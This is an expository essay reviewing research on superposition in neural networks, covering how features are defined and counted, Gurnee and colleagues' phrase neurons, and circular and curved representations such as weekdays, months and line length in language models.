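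Retraining a network from different random initializations could in principle distinguish incidental polysemanticity from superposition. Incidental polysemanticity depends on the initialization, so different features should share neurons in each run. In toy models of superposition, interference tended to be between features that rarely occur together, so the same kinds of feature should share neurons in every run.

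### Three neurons for "social security"

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in seven trained language models from the openly available Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to $k$ neurons. If a probe with $k=1$ detects a feature, a single neuron carries it. If the probe needs several neurons, the feature may be spread across them.

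They expected superposition in the early layers, where a model has to combine tokens into words and phrases. "Social security" is two tokens, and together they mean something different from the two words apart. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and even if only a small fraction of them matter, they far outnumber the neurons in a layer. Pairs are also well suited to superposition because only one pair, the current token and the one before it, can be active at each position.

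Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 such compound words. For each one, they found many neurons that fired on the compound but not on pairs containing only one of its words. On a much larger body of text, these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, so no single neuron was reliable. But the summed activations of three neurons from one layer almost perfectly separated "social security" from all other token combinations they observed.

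If each of the three neurons responds to 10% of all pairs, independently of the others, an unrelated pair has a 0.1% chance of activating all three, so the sum picks out "social security" with few false alarms. A hundred neurons contain 161,700 different sets of three, so in principle such a code can represent far more phrases than there are neurons.

The experiment does not show that the models represent more features than they have neurons. In the rotation and redundancy examples, reading a feature also requires combining several polysemantic neurons, even though the features do not outnumber the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues probed for just over 100 features in total, while the smallest model has about 12,000 neurons. They established that the code is distributed, but the claim that it represents more phrases than there are neurons rests on how many phrases a language model plausibly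 needs.

They also pointed out that a feature may need several neurons because it is a combination of other features. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. A probe would then fail with one neuron and succeed with three, just as it would in superposition. This explanation fits "social security" less well, since its three neurons also respond to many unrelated phrases.

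The weights provide separate evidence. Gurnee and colleagues constructed an idealised network that detects phrases in superposition, and it has large input weights and large negative biases. The first quarter of the layers in the real models showed much more of this pattern than the rest. This is stronger evidence than the three neurons alone, because Gurnee and colleagues derived the pattern from the theory, but other mechanisms might also produce it.

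Not everything in these models appeared to be in superposition. Some middle-layer neurons seemed to respond to one broad property of the text, such as being in French. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. Gurnee and colleagues called their results the clearest evidence to date of superposition in full-scale language models, but also "not always conclusive", and both descriptions seem fair.

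### Scaling laws, experts and sorting

The loss of a language model falls as a power of its size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) shows that superposition can produce such a power law in toy models for a wide range of data. The lower bound on overlap given earlier may explain why. If there are far more features than the $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least about $1/m$. If interference accounts for most of the loss, doubling the width should then roughly halve the loss.

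The comparison with real language models measures only the output head, the matrix that turns the last activation vector into a score for each possible next token. If each token counts as one feature, the number of features in the head is known. A model with 50,000 tokens and only 1,000 dimensions must therefore have overlapping token directions. This makes the head the strongest case for superposition in real models, but the least informative about the hidden layers, where the number of features is in dispute. The fit to the scaling law is also indirect evidence, because a rival theory that Gurnee and colleagues discuss attributes the gains of larger models to their learning increasingly rare features.

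Even research on mixture-of-experts models can rely on toy networks. Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would have less superposition than dense models, which run all their neurons on every input. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* with the 2022 set-up, using synthetic features and a small network in place of each expert. A dense network with 100 features and 20 dimensions represented the most features per dimension. When they divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, the number of features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose.

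The prediction therefore held in toy models. Superposition also gave the dense network a lower loss, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues hope that mixture-of-experts models can be easier to interpret "without sacrificing performance", but in their experiments these models performed somewhat worse. They did not measure superposition in a trained language model, so it remains unknown whether the large mixture-of-experts models now in use have less of it.

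*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports cases in which trained networks do not use superposition even when their activations are compressed. It uses a sparse autoencoder to measure the effective number of features per neuron. On two small tasks, reversing a sequence and sorting one, the networks began with about 0.3 features per neuron or more. As the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, this rose towards 1. With further compression, the networks failed at the task instead of representing more features than neurons. The likely reason is that the features in these tasks are not sparse, and toy models predict superposition only when features are sparse. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and the measure depends on how well the autoencoder identifies the features.

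### Storing more features than a layer can compute

A layer can store far more features than it can compute. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its number of neurons, $m$, so storing $n$ sparse features takes a number of neurons roughly proportional to $\log n$. But Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for certain families of simple logical tasks, a network with $m$ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ features.

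The core of the argument is a count of the bits that the weights must hold. Suppose a network has a million inputs, each on or off, and a million outputs, each of which shows whether both inputs in a particular pair are on. There are about 500 billion possible pairs, so specifying the pair takes about 39 bits for one output and about 39 million bits for all of them. The weights must contain this information, because only the weights differ between networks built for different sets of pairs. If each weight holds 8 bits, the network needs almost five million weights, enough to fill a square matrix with about 2,200 rows. If only a few outputs are active at a time, storing all million could take a small fraction of that width.

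This result limits superposition in computation but does not rule it out. By this count, 2,200 neurons might still compute a million features, or about 450 per neuron. A network could still be a noisy simulation of a much larger one, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, but the larger network can't be exponentially larger if it has to compute features and not just store them.

The bound doesn't establish whether training finds such solutions. The absolute-value network seemed to show that it does, but *Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that the computation in the 2022 experiments is close to trivial. It also objects that, because the hidden layer is narrower than the input, it is hard to tell whether the shared neurons are computing in superposition or getting a low loss in some other way. The neutral term "compressed computation" covers networks that appear to compute more functions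 than they have neurons, however they do it.

Researchers built a toy model in 2025 to exhibit compressed computation, but Bhagat and colleagues (2025) showed that it did not produce computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) reached a different result in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* after changing the loss from squared errors to fourth powers of the errors.

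The change matters because the fourth-power loss penalizes small errors much less, relative to large ones, than the squared loss does. Under the squared loss, one error of size 1 adds 1 to the total, and so do a hundred errors of size 0.1. Under the fourth-power loss, the single error still adds 1, but the hundred small ones together add only 0.01. The fourth-power loss therefore favours networks that make small errors on every feature over networks that handle some features well and ignore the others. Superposition produces small errors spread across many features.

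Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network to compute the ReLU of each input. It learned a sparse code in which each input activates its own subset of neurons, much like the three neurons for "social security". The trained network did better than the versions they designed by hand, and they did not fully understand how it reads out its answers. Together with the result of Bhagat and colleagues, their work makes computation in superposition a real possibility, but one that depends on the loss and does not follow just from having too few neurons. Large language models are trained with yet another loss, based on the probability they give to the correct next token.

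### What would settle the question

Reviews have not treated superposition in trained networks as settled. Bereska and Gavves, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), presented it as a hypothesis and noted that research on it often uses simplified models. Shi and colleagues (2026) still list open theoretical and empirical questions about it. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), list it among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability.

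If tokens count as features, the output head is certainly in superposition. Superposition is also the most plausible explanation of how early layers recognise phrases. There is less direct evidence for it in the middle layers, where researchers look for concepts such as deception. Sparse autoencoders find many more interpretable latents than a layer has dimensions, but whether this confirms superposition depends on how much one trusts the method.

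We lack a count of the features in a real layer that does not come from a method that assumes superposition. Shi and colleagues define a suitable quantity, the packing degree, as the number of overlapping features that a single decoder can recover, divided by $m$. A value above 1 would show that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers can compute it in toy models because they know the feature directions, but in a trained network they must estimate those directions first.

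Probes could avoid part of this problem, since the researcher names the concepts in advance. But the researcher would need to probe for more concepts than the layer has dimensions and show that they are separate features. Gurnee and colleagues' examples include "French", "French noun" and "French verb". If all three count as features, along with similar concepts for every other language and part of speech, the total can quickly exceed the number of dimensions. If "French noun" is only the combination of "French" and "noun", the total may never exceed it.

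## Is "feature" defined well enough to be counted?

Suppose a layer with 1,000 dimensions represents 100 languages and 10 parts of speech. It has 110 features if pairings such as "French noun" don't count and 1,110 if they do, although the network is the same either way.

The claim that a layer has more features than dimensions depends on what counts as one feature. Some comparisons don't need a precise definition, and we can say that Switzerland has more hills than the Netherlands without defining "hill". But a layer has an exact number of dimensions, and the number of features can be above or below it depending on how features are counted.

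Features are hard to count partly because researchers use the word "feature" for two different things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the part of the network that carries the information, such as a direction. The content is what the information is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both counts depend on how the network works, but the count of contents also depends on how finely one divides up the world.

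Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network count as features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" can refer to neurons, directions or circuit nodes, among other things, and attributes the ambiguity to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. The three neurons that together pick out "social security" could be counted as three features or as one, depending on the definition.

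A precise definition of "feature" would not be enough on its own. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) contrasts interpretability's loose definitions with an exact one from deep learning theory, which describes an input by how much the network's output would change if each weight were adjusted slightly. That description always has one entry per weight, so it can't be used to tell whether a layer is in superposition.

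### Three working definitions

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and thought it important not to commit to one too early.

One option was to count any function of the input as a feature, but this makes superposition trivial. Ten yes-or-no properties of a text can combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, so there are $2^{1024}$, or roughly $10^{308}$, yes-or-no functions of them. Any layer that represents the ten properties would contain enough information to compute all of these functions, so it would have far more features than dimensions.

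Elhage and colleagues objected that features seem special, since the same ones form reliably in different models. They also thought that "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" are mixtures of features. Sparsity makes this intuition more precise. If cats and cars each appear in 1% of images, independently, the pair (cat, car) has an average of 0.02 nonzero values per image. The pair (cat + car, cat − car) carries the same information but has about 0.04.

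Another option was to count the properties that humans can understand, but the total then depends on what humans know. Elhage and colleagues gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If it discovered an important chemical structure that no chemist understood, the structure would not be a feature until a chemist worked it out, even though nothing in the network had changed.

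"Toy Models of Superposition" treats a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in vision models above a certain size. The definition is not trivial, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the property.

Elhage and colleagues defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular. To check that a neuron in the larger network is dedicated to one property, a researcher must already be able to tell one property from a mixture of several. The definition also doesn't specify how large the network must be, and in the toy models even very large networks can keep many features in superposition. If a property has no neuron of its own in a given network, it may not be a feature, or the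 network may be too small. Elhage and colleagues therefore called the definition unhelpful for features that researchers only hypothesise about or observe in superposition, which they considered the much more common case.

They also often imagined infinitely many features, with importance falling towards zero. This assumes that there are more features than any layer has dimensions. How many of them a layer represents is still an empirical question, and answering it requires a standard for "represents" as well as for "feature".

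### Atoms, features and single meanings

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith tried to separate the assumptions behind this picture. Smith worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind but was giving his own views. He used "atom" for a direction in activation space and "feature" for the property or variable that an atom represents. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that atoms represent some or many of a network's features, and the strong one is that they represent all or the vast majority.

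Smith considered the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one much more speculative. Finding many linear features is not strong evidence that there are no nonlinear ones, because a search for directions would return directions even if the network also contained nonlinear features.

Smith also identified a monosemanticity assumption, that each atom has a single meaning which a person can understand in isolation. This could be false even if the strong hypothesis is true, because a network could compute entirely with atoms in superposition while many of them matched no human concept. Only the two assumptions together imply that a large enough catalogue of interpretable features would describe the network completely. He argued that researchers who judge a dictionary by how many of its latents people can explain are relying on the monosemanticity assumption, usually without stating it.

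Smith's simplest objection was that "dog" looks like a simple concept but could also be seen as a compound of many breeds, so it is unclear whether "dog" and "greyhound" are both features, or whether one is simpler than the other. Sparsity, which favoured "cat" and "car" over their mixtures, doesn't settle this. If a dictionary has 200 latents for 200 breeds, one latent is active for each dog, just as with a single "dog" latent, and the breed latents reconstruct the activations more accurately. The same reasoning favours ever finer divisions. Smith cited Leo Gao's remark that a wide enough autoencoder could learn one atom for every data point, which would reconstruct the data without explaining it.

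Smith's other example was a counter in a program that repeats a step several times. The counter has a definite function, but it matches no property of the program's input or output, so someone who studied only the inputs that activate it would struggle to label it. A definition of "feature" based on interpretable properties of the input would exclude it. Smith did not claim that language models contain such counters, but he saw no reason why they shouldn't.

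Smith also doubted that an atom has one fixed meaning. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, he found several latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But many of them looked more specialised on the inputs that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset. Paraphrasing Wittgenstein, he concluded that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which need not be the same everywhere. This is hard to reconcile with what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, the property that a feature's meaning does not depend on the values of other features. They regard it as the most important property a representation can have.

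In a later review of the essay, Smith thought he should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He now considered one objection fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must explain how the feature understands the concept, and pointing to another feature only repeats the problem. He was less critical of, but still sceptical about, a version that treats atoms as the network's main internal format and leaves open whether people can interpret them.

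The regress is a good objection to the claim that finding a "French" direction explains how a network recognises French. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that a layer contains more directions than dimensions, since we can count directions without assuming that any of them understands anything. But it does make it harder to say which directions to count, if we can't take their meaning for granted.

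### Can the definition wait?

Elhage and colleagues defended their caution about definitions by citing the philosopher Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*. In the book, a class tries to prove that the number of corners of a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. Some solids seem to break the formula, including a star-shaped one with twelve spikes. If each five-pointed star counts as one face, the total is $12 - 30 + 12 = -6$, but if each visible triangle counts as a face, it is $32 - 90 + 60 = 2$. The pupils learn what they should mean by "face" and "polyhedron" by working on the proof.

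This is a fair defence of doing research without a settled definition, since people found curve detectors without one and a premature definition might have ruled out something important. But Lakatos's pupils can see what each convention implies, because the star has a definite number of faces under each. Nobody can yet use the definition based on larger networks to count the features in a layer of a language model.

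Williams and colleagues reply more boldly that researchers should stop looking for the correct unit. Biologists choose whether to study ecosystems, organs or cells according to what they want to explain, without asking which level is the real one. If there is no single true decomposition, Williams and colleagues point out, then it is not a problem when a larger dictionary splits one latent into several, though researchers often treat it as one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

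Letting the right number of features depend on the researcher's purpose removes the problem of dogs and greyhounds, but then "this layer has more features than dimensions" is no longer a fact about the layer alone.

The safety argument may hold even if there is no single correct number of features. A list of countries and a list of provinces can both cover all the land on Earth, and similarly two researchers could disagree about how many features a network has while both holding a complete list. Each entry also needs to be specific enough for someone to judge whether it is dangerous. A list with the single entry "everything the network does" is complete but useless, and so is a list with one entry per data point.

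### Counting what a decoder can recover

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, supplied the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues use, with its overlapping directions and single decoder. They start with a set of features with values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, whose directions add up to the activation vector $h$ as before. A decoder is any rule that turns $h$ into estimates $\hat x_1, \dots, \hat x_n$. Its score on feature $i$ is

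$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i - \hat x_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[x_i]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a decoder that always guesses the feature's average value scores 0. The decoder recovers a feature if it scores at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the stated tolerance. The packing degree is then the size of the largest set of features in superposition, divided by $m$.

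The count now depends on explicit choices, such as the tolerance and the type of decoder. In the earlier example, two features share one dimension and each is active on 1% of inputs. With a ReLU decoder, each feature's score is $1 - 0.0001/0.0099 \approx 0.9899$. If the tolerance is 2%, both features count and the packing degree is 2. If it is 1%, neither counts and the packing degree is 0, even if the decoder can be any function. If the decoder must be linear, the best score is 0.5, so the packing degree is 0 at either tolerance.

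Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show how much the choice of decoder matters in general. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means the network writes its features into the activations as directions, and linear accessibility means a linear decoder can read them back. If $k$ features are active at once, the number of neurons needed grows roughly in proportion to $k$ with a nonlinear decoder, but roughly with $k^2$ with a linear one. For 50 active features, ignoring constants and logarithms, the linear decoder needs about 50 times as many neurons. Even with linear access, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

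The recoverability definition settles whether "French noun" counts as a separate feature. It counts only if the layer adds a further vector on French nouns, beyond the "French" and "noun" directions. If the layer only adds those two directions together, a nonlinear decoder can still detect both properties, but "French noun" has no direction of its own and adds nothing to the count.

Sums are a different matter. Let a layer with two neurons store "cat" in one and "car" in the other, so that $h = (x_1, x_2)$. Now add a third feature to the list, $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$, the "cat + car" mixture. The same activations can be written as

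$$h = x_1\left(\tfrac34, -\tfrac14\right) + x_2\left(-\tfrac14, \tfrac34\right) + x_3\left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14\right).$$

Every direction overlaps with the others, and a linear decoder recovers all three values exactly. The packing degree is 1.5, but the layer stores only two independent numbers, each in its own neuron.

Prieto and colleagues would call this linear superposition, their term for cases where a linear decoder is enough. They show that a linear network can rebuild every feature exactly when the values vary in at most $m$ independent ways, and they count principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising correlated data, as a form of superposition. That is a reasonable use of the word, but someone who wants superposition to mean extra storage would need to exclude features that are sums of other features.

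The definition lets us count the recoverable features in a given list, but someone has to choose the list first. In their own experiments, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of text. They had 10,000 features because they chose to treat each word as a feature.

### Causal role and shortest description

A decoder can recover a property that the network never uses. One can exclude such properties by requiring a feature to affect what the network computes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a definition by Freiesleben (2026), under which a part of a model represents a concept if the part is active when the input contains an instance of the concept, and if manipulating that part changes the role the concept plays in the model's prediction.

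A causal definition greatly weakens Smith's regress argument. If a part of the network represents French because of what activates it and what it then does, nothing inside the network has to read and understand it. Freiesleben's version still excludes the loop counter because no input contains an instance of it, but one could relax that condition and keep the causal one.

The two conditions do not fix the number of features. "Dog" and "greyhound" can both meet them. So can a direction 10 degrees away from the "dog" direction, because it responds to the "dog" feature at 98% of full strength, and pushing activations along it has nearly the same effect. Williams and colleagues raise the further problem of what makes a part of a system represent cats and not cat-shaped things. Philosophers have proposed several answers, based on the part's relation to inputs, to behaviour or to other parts of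 the system, and these answers can conflict over what a given direction represents.

Description length could provide a way to count features. The features would be the entries of whichever dictionary gives the shortest total description of the activations, including the description of the dictionary itself. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and its dictionary has about a million directions, so that naming one direction takes 20 bits. Adding a "greyhound" direction, at 8 bits per number, takes 8,000 bits. If it replaces three active directions with one whenever a greyhound appears, it saves 40 bits each time (ignoring the strengths of the features). The new direction therefore shortens the total description only if greyhounds appear more than 200 times.

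This rule stops the endless splitting because a direction used for only one input would save fewer bits than the 8,000 needed to describe it in this example. But "greyhound" then counts as a feature if the dataset contains 1,000 greyhounds but not if it contains 100, even though the network is the same. The shortest description of the activations also might not match the variables the network computes with.

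### Six levels of claim about a feature

Shi and colleagues leave the definition of a feature open and distinguish six levels of claim that a researcher might establish about a candidate. The table applies these levels to a candidate "French" feature.

| Level | Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about the feature | A probe guesses whether a text is French better than a baseline that ignores the activations |
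| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature to within a tolerance | A linear probe explains 99% of the variance in "French" |
| 3. Identification | Samples of activations determine the feature's direction, apart from sign and length | A method recovers the "French" direction itself, not just its value |
| 4. Functional substitution | The reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The rest of the model behaves the same when it receives the reconstruction |
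| 5. Causal deployment | The feature affects behaviour through the pathway that the researcher claims | Removing it harms predictions on French text by way of the named connections |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account of the feature holds beyond the data used to build it | It predicts the results of new interventions, inside the model and in its behaviour |

The levels separate kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse, and a higher level does not always imply those below it. In the layer that stores "cat" and "car", a decoder recovers both values perfectly. This establishes accessibility but not identification, because the direction for "cat" is $(1, 0)$ if the list has two features and $(\tfrac34, -\tfrac14)$ if it also includes "cat + car", and both lists fit every activation. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron to zero, the loss on French text rose, which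 showed that the neuron affects behaviour. To support a claim about the pathway, they would have needed to trace the effect through later layers.

On this scale, showing that a layer has more features than dimensions requires accessibility for more than $m$ features with a single decoder. The safety claim that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits requires something close to mechanistic faithfulness, because it covers untested inputs.

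The scale can also help researchers decide what counts as one feature, although Shi and colleagues did not design it for that. An account of a layer with 110 features and one with 1,110 may predict different results when researchers intervene on French nouns, in which case the experiment gives evidence for one over the other. If they predict every intervention equally well, it is hard to see what further fact about the network could make one count correct.

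## What if features are curved or have several dimensions?

The safety argument covers only features that correspond to a direction in activation space. Researchers call features nonlinear for several reasons, and not all of them affect this argument.

A feature can be a nonlinear function of the input, such as whether a sentence contains exactly one of the words "not" and "never". This is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, which concerns only how the network stores the feature's value.

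A feature can also need several dimensions. For example, if a network stores the day of the week as a point on a circle, it needs a plane rather than a single direction to represent the day.

More seriously, a network could encode a value so that no direction, plane or other small subspace isolates it. Searching for directions or planes would then fail.

### Days of the week in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for whether a feature needs several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift the axes so that it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A position on a map might split into latitude and longitude, which are roughly independent. A dog-breed feature with one direction per breed splits because no dog activates two of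 those directions.

A circle does not split in either way. The horizontal coordinate of a point on a circle determines the vertical one apart from its sign, so the two are far from independent. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, because a circle looks the same in every orientation. Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature comes to splitting.

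They found their candidates with sparse autoencoders, using the fact that the sparsity penalty favours representing a circle with a family of similar directions. Latents can't be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three directions to reach every point on a circle. If these are 120 degrees apart, representing a point halfway between two of them requires both latents at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. If each of the seven days of the week has its own latent, representing a day requires only that latent at strength 1.

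Engels and colleagues grouped latents whose directions had a high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. In the larger model Mistral 7B they found days and months. The plots also showed a dimension for how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the measures of irreducibility. They found few other interpretable groups, and didn't know whether the method had missed some or few existed.

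A circle in a plot may play no part in the model's behaviour. To test whether it does, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every combination of day or month and duration.

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
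| Expected from random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing at the arithmetic they seem suited to, so having this geometry doesn't guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic.

In the two models that could do the task, they trained a linear probe that maps the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then replaced that point with the one for another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane therefore held enough information for the model to identify the day in the question.

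The probe was trained to find a circle, so it might have imposed one that the network doesn't use. But the sparse autoencoder's plane worked nearly as well, even though the autoencoder wasn't trained to find a circle. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the intervention moved the gap between the scores of the old and new answers to −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the probe's, where a more negative gap means a stronger effect. When both planes were reused in layer 6, the autoencoder's still gave −2.32, while the probe's gave 0.03.

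These tests show that the plane encodes the day, but they don't show that the model adds by rotating around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but does the addition elsewhere. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for addition repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12. This is compatible with the intervention results if the model reads the month from the circle and then converts it to a number.

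### A ring, or seven points?

If the circle is a single two-dimensional feature, the points between the days should also have meaning. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more closely and came to the opposite view. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the activation around it in equal steps. In an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Near the end of the network, the output changed more smoothly, which they attribute to the late layers translating activations into output almost directly.

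They also reproduced the shifts for early and late times, but the shifts were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. To check whether the model used these shifts, Gupta and colleagues gave it sentences that end just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model does represent the time of day, but not as a position between the days.

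Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day didn't put activations in the gaps between days either. With prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed at the angle of one of the two days. In ordinary web text, the preceding words moved all seven days together and did not rotate them into the gaps.

This is good evidence about weekdays in the models Gupta and colleagues studied, but part of the staircase comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, which are discrete words. A weaker staircase remained when they excluded those scores. Days are also an unusually favourable case for finding separate states, and the researchers left continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

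If only the seven points matter, the ring could be ordinary superposition, with seven one-dimensional features in a plane. Each day gets a direction of length 1, about 51 degrees from its neighbours. When Monday is active, the reading is 1 along Monday's direction, 0.62 along Tuesday's and Sunday's, and negative along the other four. Because only one day is active at a time, a decoder that subtracts 0.63, applies a ReLU and rescales recovers all seven features exactly. The pentagon in the toy models worked the same way. The number of features in the plane therefore depends on how we describe it.

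| Description of the ring | Features | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| One feature that fills a plane | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two numbers, the sine and cosine of an angle | 2 | 1 |
| Seven features, one for each day | 7 | 3.5 |

Only the last of these is superposition, so the same plot can be evidence for or against the claim that a layer has more features than dimensions.

### How correlated features form a circle

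The 2022 account of superposition doesn't explain why the days or months lie around a circle in calendar order, because a heptagon with the days shuffled would separate them just as well. This order is the main reason Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* treats the circles as evidence of structure beyond superposition. But Prieto and colleagues show that one-dimensional features can produce an ordered circle if they are correlated, which is the best argument that the circles are consistent with the original hypothesis.

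In the toy models of 2022, features mostly occur independently, so interference is noise the network has to suppress. In real text, January appears with December and February more often than with August. If December's activity helps predict January's, a network can arrange their directions so that the overlap contributes to the correct reading.

A small example shows how far this can go. Suppose a passage is about a time of year $\theta$, measured as an angle, and that the value of month $i$, relative to its average, is $x_i = \cos(\theta - 30^\circ i)$. The twelve values then vary in only two independent ways. Place the direction of month $i$ in a plane at an angle of $30^\circ i$, with a squared length of $1/6$. The reading along it is

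$$W_i\cdot h = \tfrac16\,x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j = \tfrac16\,x_i + \tfrac56\,x_i = x_i.$$

Each month's feature contributes a sixth of its own reading, and the other eleven contribute the rest. The reading is exact without a ReLU, even though the twelve features share two dimensions.

This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its twelve directions add up to 2, whereas suppressing interference with a ReLU takes directions of length about 1, whose squared lengths add up to about 12. Many networks are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights and therefore favours the circle.

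Real data only roughly fits this pattern, so Prieto and colleagues tested what networks learn. They trained ReLU autoencoders on twelve synthetic features with cyclic correlations. The autoencoders learned the circle only under strong compression, with fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, they learned pairs of opposite directions, as in the 2022 models, and with twelve, each feature got its own dimension.

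They found the same mechanism in the autoencoder that compresses a record of which common words appear in a passage. When it compressed 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they occur with. If a passage contains both "December" and "Christmas", the overlap between their directions helps to reconstruct "Christmas". If all twelve months appear, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

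The reconstruction of some words depended almost entirely on this help. The autoencoder reconstructed "Beatles" very badly when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed the false reading. The two ways of handling interference can therefore work together on a single feature.

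The experiment shows that twelve one-dimensional features can form a circle like the ones in language models, but it doesn't show that those circles formed this way. Interventions on the circle can't distinguish the two descriptions, because moving a point from January to June changes the month under either one. Prieto and colleagues also acknowledge that an autoencoder of word lists is much simpler than a language model.

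The explanation also doesn't cover every circle. Networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, form circles even when no numbers are correlated in the data. Prieto and colleagues explain these circles as numerical values that the network needs for its computation. They also trained a small network to say which of two American cities lies further north or west, again without correlations between the cities. The network learned each city's coordinates. Keeping only the subspace with the coordinates lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that subspace lowered it to 22%. They see such shapes as collections of linear values, such as a sine and a cosine, which do not require superposition. Engels and colleagues would count a circle of this kind as one feature, because its sine and cosine are not independent.

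### A curve that a model computes with

The best evidence that a language model uses a curved representation comes from a quantity with many intermediate values, the number of characters in a line of text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text with a fixed width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and decide whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, which differ in length, so counting tokens isn't enough.

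When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicts the count well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985 after the first two layers of attention, because the count also rises fairly steadily along one direction through the curve. A probe can therefore read the count accurately without showing how the network stores it.

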